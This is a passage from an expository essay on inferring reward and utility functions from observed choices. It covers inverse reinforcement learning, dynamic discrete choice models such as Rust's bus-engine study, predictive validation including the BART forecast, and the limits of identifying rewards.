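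Many actions, unlike taking a road, have uncertain results, and the 2008 method handles these badly. Suppose one action brings 5 for certain and another brings 10 or nothing with equal probability. The backward pass averages *e*^10 and *e*^0 before taking the logarithm, so it values the gamble at 9.3, as if the person chose the outcome as well as the action. Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 by measuring only the entropy of the actions, called causal entropy, which makes the gamble worth 5. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the corrected version as the most popular form of IRL.

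### Bus engines and the nested fixed point

Economists had been fitting rewards to sequences of choices since the 1980s. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher could leave a bus's engine in place or replace it with a rebuilt one. Replacement cost $8,062 on average, while an old engine had higher running costs and was more likely to break down and lose passengers' goodwill. Rust wanted to infer these costs, including the lost goodwill, which no accounts recorded.

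The main analysis used monthly records for 104 buses, with 60 engine replacements. The model defines the situation as the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. In the full records, Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from just over 80,000 to nearly 390,000 miles. If he had acted on mileage alone, he would have replaced them all at the same cutoff. As Shum explains in *Lecture notes* on the study, the model therefore needs a random term for what Zurcher knew but the data omit, such as engine noise.

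Rust's method, the nested fixed point algorithm, maximises the likelihood of the recorded decisions with one loop inside another:

1. The outer loop proposes a replacement cost and a running cost per mile.
2. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for those costs, which gives the probability of replacement at each mileage.
3. The outer loop calculates the likelihood of the recorded decisions and proposes better costs, until it can improve no further.

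The algorithm returns estimates with standard errors, so an analyst can test hypotheses about the chooser. However, it must solve the full decision problem for every set of costs it tries. This is quick with 90 mileage steps, but a description with ten measured quantities at 20 levels each would have about ten trillion situations.

Rust fixed the discount factor instead of estimating it and compared two values. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reproduced the estimates, and scaling them so that the fitted replacement cost equals the actual $8,062 puts them in dollars:

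| | Discount factor 0.9999 a month | Discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted replacement cost, in utility | 9.76 | 7.31 |
| Extra running cost per month for each further 5,000 miles, in utility | 0.0026 | 0.070 |
| The same in dollars | about $2 | about $78 |
| Extra running cost per month at 200,000 miles | about $87 | about $3,100 |

A manager who cares only about this month will spend $8,062 to replace an engine only if the old one is already extremely expensive to run, while one who looks ahead will spend it to save much smaller amounts over many months. As with the student, the inferred cost depends on the assumption about the future, which here changes it by a factor of more than 30.

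The data favour a forward-looking Zurcher (*p* = 0.0004). Ferrall found that the original program had rounded mileage up where it should have rounded down, but correcting this barely changed the test. The two groups of buses give weaker evidence separately, with *p*-values of about 0.03 and 0.05. Rejecting a discount factor of 0 also doesn't establish a discount factor of 0.9999, which would mean that Zurcher discounted costs by only about 0.1% a year. The company also moved older buses to quieter routes, which Rust acknowledged was a substitute for maintenance, but the model omits this option.

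### Using observed behaviour as a short cut

Solving the decision problem over and over is wasteful if the data already show what people do in each situation. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller turned this into a two-step estimator. The starting point is that, in a logit model, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference between their long-run values:

log(π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *b*)) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *b*)

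The first step estimates how often people take each action in each situation and where each action leads. The analyst uses these frequencies to calculate the discounted feature totals that would follow each action if people carried on as observed. The analyst also uses them to value future random terms, because an action's random term averages −log π when someone chooses that action. For the student, this average is 0.20 when she studies and 1.70 when she rests. It is higher for resting because she normally rests only when she has a good reason.

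The second step is an ordinary logit fit with the discounted totals as features and the value of the future random terms as a fixed correction. As Rawat and Rust explain, with *K* features the analyst solves *K* + 1 linear systems once, instead of solving the whole problem for every trial set of weights. The estimator returns the same kind of weights as Rust's method but less precisely, because errors in the frequencies carry over into the second step, especially in situations that few people reach. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira later suggested using the fitted weights to recalculate the choice probabilities and then repeating the second step. If the repetitions converge, they give the same estimates as maximising the likelihood of the choices with the nested fixed point, usually in less time.

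### One model, two readings of randomness

In maximum entropy IRL, the observer assumes as little as possible beyond the recorded feature totals. Rust's approach, which economists call dynamic discrete choice, models a chooser who has reasons the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that the causal-entropy version of maximum entropy IRL leads to the same model as dynamic discrete choice. The weights that make the policy match the observed feature totals are reward weights, and the policy satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Finding these weights is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the choices.

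The equivalence holds when the unseen reasons add to the reward, follow the extreme-value distribution, and are independent from one period to the next. If a student rests for four nights because she has flu, the last condition fails, and both models would misestimate her rewards in the same way.

The two fields still disagree about what the randomness is. The value of the student's evening, 1.701, consists of her average reward from studying and passing, 1.226, plus 0.475 from the random terms. To an economist, the 0.475 is the benefit of acting on reasons such as tiredness or a friend's visit. In IRL, it is the entropy of her policy, which the model adds to the reward as a bonus for varying her actions. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy for its own sake. One alternative they mention, worked out for one-off choices, is that entropy reflects the effort of finding out which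 option is better. Bayesian IRL treats the nights off as mistakes.

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) note in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* that the economists' and computer scientists' readings lead to the same inferred rewards. But the two readings can lead to different advice. If the student has good reasons for her nights off, a rule that makes her study every night lowers the value of her evenings from 1.70 to 1.50. If the nights off are mistakes, the same rule raises it from 1.23 to 1.50.

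### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to a road network with 200 million situations, one for each road segment. They fitted the rewards to 110 million recorded trips and trained separate models for different regions in parallel. A reward function suits this task better than a policy, which would need different instructions for each destination. With a reward function, Google can calculate the reward of every segment in advance and then use a fast search to find the best route to any destination.

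Even so, the full soft Bellman calculation was slow. The researchers used it only for the first few turns and assumed that drivers take the single best route after that. With ten soft steps, training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL and the routes were slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest. The small gain in accuracy is weak evidence for that.

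The final model had 360 million parameters and took 1.4 GPU-years to train. The reported improvements of 16% for driving and 24% for mopeds and scooters are relative increases in the share of trips that the model matched exactly, compared with the fastest route adjusted by hand-tuned penalties. For driving worldwide, that share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The model's suggestions are therefore closer to what drivers did, but this is only indirect evidence that they are better for drivers.

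Results for driving in nine test cities show where the improvement came from:

| Reward function | Parameters worldwide | Trips matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | – | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% |
| Weighted features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| A separate adjustment for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate adjustments | 360 million | 50.3% |

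Separate adjustments for individual road segments helped much more than a neural network did. Some corrected errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive adjustment that cancelled the mistake. Such a correction improves the route but is not a preference, so most of the 360 million numbers do not describe how drivers trade time against distance or comfort. The choice of algorithm could matter too. With both the neural network and the separate adjustments, maximum entropy IRL matched 50.1% of trips, almost as many as the new algorithm, but a method that assumes drivers always take the best route matched only 46.8%.

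### Newer estimators

Many records describe situations too complicated to list, such as the text of a novel or the view from a car. Adversarial methods handle these by training two neural networks against each other, one that produces behaviour and one that learns to distinguish it from the expert's. The first well-known version, from 2016, learns to imitate but does not yield a reward that works elsewhere. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot failed completely after researchers disabled two of its legs. A 2018 version that separates the reward from the value of future situations let the robot learn a new way to crawl.

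The method from Kang and colleagues does not require a model of where actions lead or a reward that is a weighted sum of features. One network estimates the long-run value of each action. It is trained to predict the recorded choices, with a penalty for violating the soft Bellman equation. However, the record shows only one outcome each time an action is taken. If an action is equally likely to lead to a situation worth 10 or one worth 0, the correct average is 5, but every outcome differs from it by 5. A simple penalty would count this chance difference as a violation. A second network therefore learns the average, and the method subtracts the part of the error that comes from chance.

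They prove that this training finds the correct values, up to an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, provided that the networks can represent those values and the analyst knows the reward of one action in each situation. The empirical evidence comes from simulations based on Rust's buses, including versions with far more situations, in which the method matched or outperformed the alternatives. Without a model of consequences, the analyst must assume that people's expectations match what happens, and Rawat and Rust point out that predicting behaviour under new conditions still requires such a model.

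Flexible methods have usually lacked reliable margins of error. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) provide them for quantities such as the value of a policy, even when machine learning is used to estimate the choice probabilities. They show that the logarithm of the choice probability can replace the reward when comparing policies. For the student, the logarithms are −0.20 for studying and −1.70 for resting, a difference of 1.5. The one-off fit gave the same number, but it was wrong to interpret it as enjoyment. The number measures how much better off she is studying than resting while the test goes ahead. An analyst needs the actual reward only to predict what she will do if the teacher cancels the test.

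In a 2026 application of the new tools, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang studied readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to pay for the next. They treated the text of the episodes as part of the situation and fixed the reward of giving up the story at zero. Rawat and Rust report that the fitted rewards predicted how readers responded in a field experiment. The model also suggested that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most gripping episodes and giving weaker ones away, because readers put up with a dull episode partly to reach later ones.

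## Checking how well a fitted function explains choices

Fitting always produces weights, even if the chooser decided by tossing a coin. A high CCEI doesn't show that the weights are good, because it measures how consistent the choices are and does not depend on any particular utility function. To check the weights, an analyst has to use them to predict choices that were left out of the fitting.

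### Predicting held-out choices

Adding a feature to a model never worsens its fit to the choices used for fitting, because the new feature can be given a weight of zero. Even an irrelevant feature, such as a commuter's shoe size, would probably improve the fit a little by chance. Testing the model on choices that weren't used for fitting removes this advantage. In tenfold cross-validation, the analyst splits the observed choices into ten parts, fits the weights to nine of them and predicts the tenth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been predicted once, then averages the errors.

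Which choices to hold out depends on what the analyst wants to predict. If a commuter faces the same menu every day, holding out random days mostly tests whether the model can reproduce her habits. Holding out all of some people's choices tests whether the fitted weights apply to new people, and holding out the latest months tests whether weights fitted to earlier choices still apply.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out choices in which the person took the option that the model thought most likely. It treats a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%. The log-likelihood, averaged here over the held-out choices, takes confidence into account. With two options, a coin scores ln 0.5, or −0.693. If the fitted model scores −0.50, then

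pseudo-R² = 1 − (−0.50 / −0.693) = 0.28

A model that gave the chosen option a probability of 61% every time would also score −0.50. A pseudo-R² of 0 means the model does no better than a coin flip, and a pseudo-R² of 1 would require it to give every chosen option a probability of 100%. Pseudo-R² is not the share of variance explained, so 0.28 is a better fit than it looks.

The score also depends on the baseline. In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, Train (1977) fitted a logit model to the journeys of 771 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, who could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus, or drive to a bus. The model's total log-likelihood was −595.8, compared with −1,069.0 if all four options are equally likely, so its pseudo-R² was 0.44. But 56% of the workers drove alone, so equal chances were a weak baseline. Against a baseline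 that uses the sample shares as every worker's probabilities, the pseudo-R² falls to about 0.29. The model's accuracy was 68%, 12 percentage points better than guessing that everyone drives alone. All these scores come from the workers used to fit the model, so they are probably a little too high.

### Calibration

Suppose two models each correctly predict 78% of held-out choices between two options. One always assigns its predicted option a probability of 78% and has an average log-likelihood of −0.53. The other always assigns 99% and averages −1.02, because each wrong prediction has a log-likelihood of −4.6. That is worse than the −0.69 it would get by assigning 50% to every option. The second model is badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often people choose the options. To check calibration, an analyst can group held-out predictions by probability, such as all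 those between 70% and 80%, and see how often people chose the predicted option.

Overconfidence of this kind is easy to correct by rescaling the weights. Multiplying all the second model's weights by about 0.28 would lower its 99% to 78% without changing any exchange rate. But rescaling won't help if a model predicts too many taxi rides on long trips and too few on short ones. That pattern suggests a missing feature or a utility function of the wrong shape.

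Fitting a logit model with a constant for each option makes the predicted shares equal the actual shares in the data used for fitting. This match is no evidence that the model is right, so calibration also has to be checked on held-out choices. A well-calibrated model may still be of little use. If 71% of commuters take a taxi, a model that gives everyone a 71% chance of taking one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which commuters are more likely to do so.

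### How much there was to predict

An accuracy of 78% is hard to judge without knowing how well a simple rule does and how well any model could do. Suppose the rule "take the cheaper option" is right 70% of the time, and commuters who face the same menu twice repeat their choice 85% of the time. If we treat 85% as the ceiling, the model has captured

(78 − 70) / (85 − 70) = 53%

of what was predictable beyond the simple rule. This figure is sensitive to small errors. With 200 held-out choices, the standard error of the 78% is about 3 points, and a change of that size in either direction would move the 53% to about a third or nearly three-quarters.

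The repeat rate can also understate the ceiling. Someone who takes the taxi on 92% of mornings makes the same choice on two given mornings only 85% of the time, but always predicting the taxi is right 92% of the time. If every menu were like this, the fitted model would have captured only 36% of what was predictable. Memory can make the repeat rate overstate the ceiling, since people who remember their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent.

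Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a general version of this ratio:

completeness = (error of naive rule − error of model) / (error of naive rule − lowest achievable error)

With errors of 30%, 22% and 15%, this again gives 53%. They estimate the lowest achievable error with table lookup, which predicts each response from other people's responses to exactly the same menu. It assumes nothing about how menus relate to one another, so with enough data it captures every pattern in the recorded features. But it needs many responses to each menu, so it fails when prices vary so finely that almost every menu is unique.

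They applied the measure to cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to distort probabilities. The theory was 95% complete at predicting the sure amounts that people consider as good as various lotteries. Its mean squared error was 67.38, which is hard to interpret on its own. The best model of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. Researchers who study lotteries therefore have little to gain from a better formula and should look for new features, while a better theory of how people imitate random sequences could improve predictions a lot without new features.

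A model can be 100% complete and still omit something important. If nobody recorded the commuters' moods, the ceiling on predictive accuracy leaves mood out too. Completeness also depends on which menus the experimenter chose, and a sufficiently flexible model can score highly on almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how badly the model fits made-up data. The reasoning is similar to that of Bronars's test with random shoppers. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), completeness and restrictiveness seem to conflict, and machine learning algorithms tend to be complete because they rule out so little.

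Completeness also scores a theory using its best-fitting parameters, even if the theory gives no way to identify them in advance. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a probabilistic version based on the theory's whole range of predictions. A theory scores lower on this version if many of its allowed parameter values predict badly.

### Utility functions against flexible predictors

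When menus are too varied for table lookup, a large neural network can provide a rough ceiling on predictive accuracy. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many pairs as in the largest earlier dataset. They paid each participant according to one randomly selected gamble. They used neural networks to fit the best version of each theory to about 9,000 pairs, then tested its predictions on about 1,000 others. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model predicted the gamble that most people chose. The last column shows how far each model got from chance (50%) towards the unconstrained network's 84.81%.

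| Model | Accuracy | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned utility function for money | 81.41% | 90% |
| Prospect theory, with learned weights on probabilities too | 82.33% | 93% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% | 98% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% | 100% |

These shares are probably too high, because an even better predictor may exist and a coin flip is an easy baseline to beat. Even so, the simplest model in the table comes within 3.4 points of the network.

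Most of what the fitted utility function missed seems to come from people comparing the two gambles. The largest improvement in the study came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. An ordinary utility function cannot do this, since it gives each option the same number whatever the alternative. The mixture-of-theories model does this by switching between two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the menu. In one of the utility functions, losses count for more than equal gains. When one gamble is clearly better than the other, the model uses a fixed probability that people will choose the worse one.

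The flexible models needed a lot of data. On datasets the size of those in earlier studies, theories designed by people usually predicted better than the learned ones. An analyst with a few hundred choices should probably start with a simple utility function.

Centaur is a language model fitted to human behaviour in a much wider range of tasks than gambles. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 160 psychology experiments described in words, which included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of held-out participants better than models that psychologists had built for the particular tasks, and Binz and colleagues presented it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition.

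Pirolli (2025) criticises that description in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that Centaur is leading towards a unified model of behaviour without any cognition in it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar concerns about inferring matching mechanisms from matching behaviour. A more practical problem for someone who wants a utility function is that Centaur gives a probability for each option but no weights. An analyst could vary the fares and times in its instructions and work out an exchange rate from its answers, but would then have to check that real commuters trade money for time at the same rate. Centaur may be more useful as a ceiling on predictive accuracy, to show how much a simple utility function is missing.

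Language models can also help by supplying features. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared three ways of recording what people like: their past interactions with items, free-form text describing their tastes, and a table of features that a language model extracted from the text. The usual method for interaction records is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from people with similar histories. Text gave much better predictions than this method when there were few interactions, and remained competitive as the histories grew. The extracted features kept most of the text's predictive power, and combining all three records worked best. An analyst could put such features into an ordinary logit model, which might give both accurate predictions and readable weights.

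### Good predictions from wrong weights

The commuter model that left out mood, and so valued time at $29 an hour instead of $24, would pass a test on held-out choices, because speed and mood are correlated in those choices too. If a new taxi company were as fast as the existing one and also charged $10 more than the bus, but its cars were as unpleasant as the bus, the model would still predict that 71% of commuters would take the taxi, when only 60% would.

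Train's model shows how uncertain the weights can be even when the fit looks respectable. The estimated value of time was 2.27 times the worker's after-tax wage for driving and 0.91 times for riding public transport. Train thought rush-hour traffic might explain the gap but found the values higher than expected, especially for driving. Giving driving time and public transport time the same weight lowered the values, but the model then fit the data significantly worse.

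Testing a fitted function under changed conditions gives stronger evidence because it can separate features that were correlated in the original data. It can also reverse the ranking of models. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared predictions of how people value lotteries. Flexible algorithms did better when the training and test data came from the same setting, but economic models did better when the settings differed.

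### The BART forecast

The opening of San Francisco's BART railway let McFadden's team run a test of this kind. They surveyed travellers before it opened and, as Access Magazine describes, interviewed the same people again in 1975. Train took the model fitted to the 771 workers and added the options of reaching BART on foot, by bus or by car. The logit formula makes it easy to add options, but nobody could yet estimate the constants that account for the new options' unmeasured features. Train assumed that walking to BART would be like walking to a bus, and driving to BART like driving to a bus.

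Train compared the predictions with what people did, first with all the options and then without walking to BART:

| Journey to work | Predicted, all options | Actual, all options | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
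| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

With all the options included, the model predicted almost twice as many BART commuters as there were. It predicted that 7.5% of workers would walk to a station and ride BART, but only 0.6% did. Train then removed this option, along with the four people who had chosen it, and the prediction for BART became almost exact.

McFadden's well-known figures appear to come from this second calculation. ACCESS Magazine (2002) printed predicted and actual shares for the same four kinds of journey with his article, and all eight numbers match the last two columns. If the figures do come from this calculation, the 6.3% forecast covered only some of the people who would take BART, because it left out the option on which the model had failed. The agreement to a tenth of a point was also partly luck, because the standard error of BART's share was about 1 point in a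 sample of about 635 workers (four people made up 0.63% of it).

The full prediction of 12.3% was still closer than the official forecast of about 15%, but its advantage was much smaller than it appears from McFadden's figures. BART's own forecast of total ridership, a different measure, was wrong by a similar proportion. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that BART forecast 258,500 riders for 1975, compared with an actual 131,400.

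Train looked for the cause of the errors. The logit model's treatment of similar options, as with the red and blue buses, was at most part of the explanation, because two models designed to avoid that problem still overpredicted public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit model. Faulty data was another possible cause. The walking times to bus stops in 1975 came from a plan for 1980 that included extra bus lines, so they were too short, which would explain why the model predicted too many bus riders.

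The main problem with BART seems to have been the constant. When Train fitted a new model to choices made after the opening, walking to BART was significantly less attractive than its measured features implied. Train found no significant difference between BART and buses in the weights on riding, waiting or walking time. This gives some support to the original weights, but the sample had only about 43 BART commuters, so the tests could easily have missed a difference. Holding out some of the original 771 workers would not have exposed the wrong constant, since none of them could have taken BART.

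## Why many utility functions fit the same behaviour

A fitted utility function can predict held-out choices well even when many other functions would predict them equally well. Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. One-off choices in a logit model identify the differences in utility between options, which is enough for most purposes. Sequences of choices identify much less, because the observer sees only the combined effect of an action's immediate and later consequences.

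Two extreme cases show that a good fit can mean very little. One is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action a best one. Random utility models avoid this problem because they predict that a person with this reward would choose between two actions with equal probability, and most people don't. But these models also have a trivial solution. As Rawat and Rust point out, the analyst can set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability with which people choose it. For the student, these rewards are −0.20 and −1.70, the same numbers used earlier to compare policies. The sum inside the logarithm of the soft Bellman equation is then 0.82 + 0.18 = 1, so every situation has a value of zero. She therefore has no reason to look ahead, and the logit formula returns the 82% that the analyst started with. The analyst can fit any behaviour this way, so the perfect fit doesn't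 explain why she chooses as she does.

### Moving reward from one period to another

Between these extremes lies a whole family of rewards that fit. Choose any number *h*(*s*) for each situation and replace the reward *r*(*s*, *a*) with

*r*(*s*, *a*) + β × (average of *h*(*s*′) over the situations that action *a* may lead to) − *h*(*s*)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this change, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy as it was. The reason is that the additions cancel. Over a whole sequence they come to

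(β*h*(*s*₁) − *h*(*s*₀)) + β(β*h*(*s*₂) − *h*(*s*₁)) + … = −*h*(*s*₀)

which depends only on where the chooser starts, so she cannot affect it. They also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change may alter the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

Cao and colleagues describe every reward function that fits a logit chooser's policy in a known environment. The analyst can pick any value for each situation, and exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy. With ten situations and three actions, for example, there are 30 rewards to find. The three probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so the policy provides only 20 independent numbers, which leaves ten free. Setting all ten values to zero gives the log-probability reward.

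Suppose traders decide each year whether to run a market stall. Starting one costs €5,000, and the trader has the stall from the following year. A year of trading earns €1,000, selling the stall earns €3,000, and staying out earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 and random terms of the usual scale, measured in thousands of euros, 42% of people without a stall start one each year and 94% of stallholders keep theirs.

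An analyst who doesn't know what a used stall sells for might assume that it is worthless. This amounts to shaping with *h* = 3 for having a stall and 0 for not having one. In thousands of euros, selling up now brings 3 − 3 = 0, a year of trading brings 1 + 2.7 − 3 = 0.7, and starting costs 5 − 2.7 = 2.3. These rewards reproduce the 42% and the 94% exactly, but some of their predictions are wrong:

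| | Chance of starting, true rewards | Chance of starting, resale value assumed to be zero |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 42% | 42% |
| Everyone who starts gets a €1,000 grant | 50% | 50% |
| A grant covers half the starting cost | 62% | 51% |
| The council turns away half of new traders, who lose what they spent | 19% | 32% |

In the last row, the environment has changed so that starting no longer guarantees a stall. The inferred starting cost of €2,300 already includes a €2,700 deduction for the stall's later resale. Half of new traders will now never have a stall to sell, but the fitted reward still includes the full deduction for all of them.

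This does not contradict the 1999 theorem. If the extra reward depends on the situation a trader actually reaches, it adjusts when the environment changes, and adding it does not change which policy is best in any environment. A fitted reward for each action instead has the old environment's averages built into it.

### Three ways to pin the reward down

The most common remedy is to assume that the reward of one action in each situation is known. For the stalls, that could mean staying out and selling up. In a logit model, the value of a situation equals the long-run value of any action in it minus the logarithm of that action's probability. People without a stall stay out 57.9% of the time, and stallholders sell up 6.4% of the time, so in thousands of euros

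value without a stall = 0 + 0.9 × (value without a stall) − ln 0.579, which gives 5.46

value with a stall = 3 + (0.9 × 5.46) − ln 0.064 = 10.66

reward for starting = ln 0.421 + 5.46 − (0.9 × 10.66) = −5.0

The calculation still produces an answer when the assumed rewards are wrong. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) studies this in a model of firms that enter and leave a market. Economists usually set entry costs, fixed costs or scrap values to zero because data on them are extremely rare. Suppose the stallholders' €1,000 a year is really €1,500 in takings minus €500 in rent, and the analyst overlooks the rent. To explain why so few people start and some sell up despite the higher profit, the analyst has to raise the inferred starting cost to €9,500 and the resale value to €8,000. A grant for half the starting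 cost would then seem to make it worth opening and closing stalls repeatedly, with 81% of outsiders starting each year and only 43% of stallholders carrying on. The correct figures are 62% and 73%. Assuming a zero resale value instead lowers the inferred starting cost, sometimes below zero, and a subsidy that halves a negative cost will seem to discourage people from starting.

A second remedy is to restrict the form of the reward. Rust's bus study used a replacement cost and a running cost per mile instead of a separate reward for each of 90 mileage steps. Another common restriction is to assume that the reward depends on the situation but not on the action. Behaviour can contradict this assumption, because it usually has to satisfy more equations than there are unknown values. Even when behaviour is consistent with the assumption, more than one set of rewards may fit. Suppose a nurse alternates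 between day and night shifts whatever she does. Adding 1 to the reward of every day shift and subtracting 1/0.9 from the reward of every night shift would not change her choices. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding such cases. They also show that a known deadline can help. If the reward of each action stays the same as the deadline approaches, changes in behaviour reveal how much the chooser cares about the future, provided her actions have sufficiently varied effects.

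The third remedy is to watch people with the same rewards in two different environments. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of choices identify the reward, up to adding the same constant everywhere, if the environments differ enough in their discount factors or in where actions lead. To check whether they differ enough, let *w* and *w*′ assign a number to each situation, and let *E* and *E*′ stand for averages over the next situation in the first and second environment. The condition is that

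*w*(*s*) − β*E*[*w* after *a*] = *w*′(*s*) − β′*E*′[*w*′ after *a*], for every situation *s* and action *a*,

has no solution in which both *w* and *w*′ vary from one situation to another. Any such solution would be a way of moving reward between periods that neither set of choices could detect.

The two reward functions predict different responses to the council's new rule. If the share of people who start a stall falls from 42% to 19%, the analyst can reject the reward function with a resale value of zero, which predicted a fall to only 32%. But the analyst would learn nothing about resale values from a trial of €1,000 grants, however many traders took part, because both reward functions predict the same response to the grants.

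The theorem assumes that the policies are known exactly. With real data, if the two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated probabilities can lead to large errors in the rewards. The traders must also know about the new rule and have the same preferences as before, which is harder to defend when the two environments are two cities with different residents. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also covers other kinds of data, and notes that different sources may remove different parts of the ambiguity.

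### Predictions that hold anyway

An analyst may not need to identify the reward, because some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the behaviour. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out which. The predictions agree when a fixed amount is added to a reward, as the €1,000 grant showed, and generally when an action is removed. If the council banned new stalls, for example, the predicted share of stallholders who sell up each year would fall from 6% to about 0.1% under both sets of rewards, because nobody who sold could come back.

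Utility functions that fit the same observed behaviour generally give different predictions about what people would do if their actions led to different outcomes. The same is true for predictions about proportional subsidies, except under restrictive conditions, and about what would happen if one group had another group's costs. Restricting the utility function to a particular form can make many of these predictions reliable, if that form is correct. Even when all the utility functions give the same prediction about behaviour, the estimate of how much people gain or lose may still depend on the assumptions used to choose among them.

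Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested this on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Paul Scott, one of the group, had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. They added data on land resale prices, which they treated as a measure of what land in each state is worth to its owner, and rejected those zeros. The old and new models gave identical predictions of how land use would respond to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite predictions for a rise in the cost of replanting, which is similar to a tax on fertiliser. The test relies on further assumptions about the land market, but it shows that a model can be reliable for one policy question and unreliable for another.

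If a prediction is not safe, the analyst can report a range. Suppose the analyst knows only that a used stall sells for between nothing and €4,000. The grant for half the starting cost would then raise the chance of starting to between 51% and 66%. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop methods for computing such ranges in large problems and apply them to firms' decisions to export. Each further assumption narrows the range, so a reader can see how much of a conclusion comes from the assumption rather than the data.

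### Choosers who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the chooser does what is best for her, apart from random terms. Without that assumption, the ambiguity is much worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour. If a traveller takes the bus every morning, she may like the bus and choose what she likes, hate the bus and reliably choose what she hates, or care about nothing and follow the rule "take the bus".

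Any behaviour, however complicated, fits many reward functions. Someone who maximises *R* acts exactly like someone who minimises −*R*, and someone with a reward of zero could act the same way by following a rule. Watching a person in more environments doesn't help, because the maximiser and the minimiser would act alike in all of them. If a machine tries to help the person on this evidence alone, its actions will always be at least half as bad as the worst it could have done, according to some reward function that fits their behaviour.

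When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The rule-follower adds hardly anything to this except a reward of zero, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. A realistic account is longer because it also has to say how far each action falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Turning a realistic account into its opposite takes only two minus signs,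 one for the planner and one for the reward, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it.

The results about the rule-follower and the minus signs are proved, given a programming language in which a few basic operations are short, but the claim that the realistic account is much longer is a conjecture. The evidence for it includes disagreements between cultures, and even within one person, about what counts as rational. The argument also assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. A real observer has only a limited record of choices, and a rule that merely lists them predicts nothing about new choices, whereas a utility function does predict them. Held-out choices can therefore count against many rule-followers, but never against the minimiser, because it is predicted to make the same choices as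 the maximiser.

One reply is that fairly modest assumptions about human error would be enough. Assuming that people usually pick the better option when the choice is easy and they know the facts rules out both the traveller who always picks what she hates and the one who cares about nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann are sympathetic. They hope that, given a few minimal assumptions about planners and rewards, enough data will settle the rest, and they point out that people must already share some such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. But they reject the idea that these assumptions could come from observing behaviour, and call them normative because the assumptions determine what counts as a mistake.

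I think the reply succeeds against the extreme cases but leaves the ordinary ones open.

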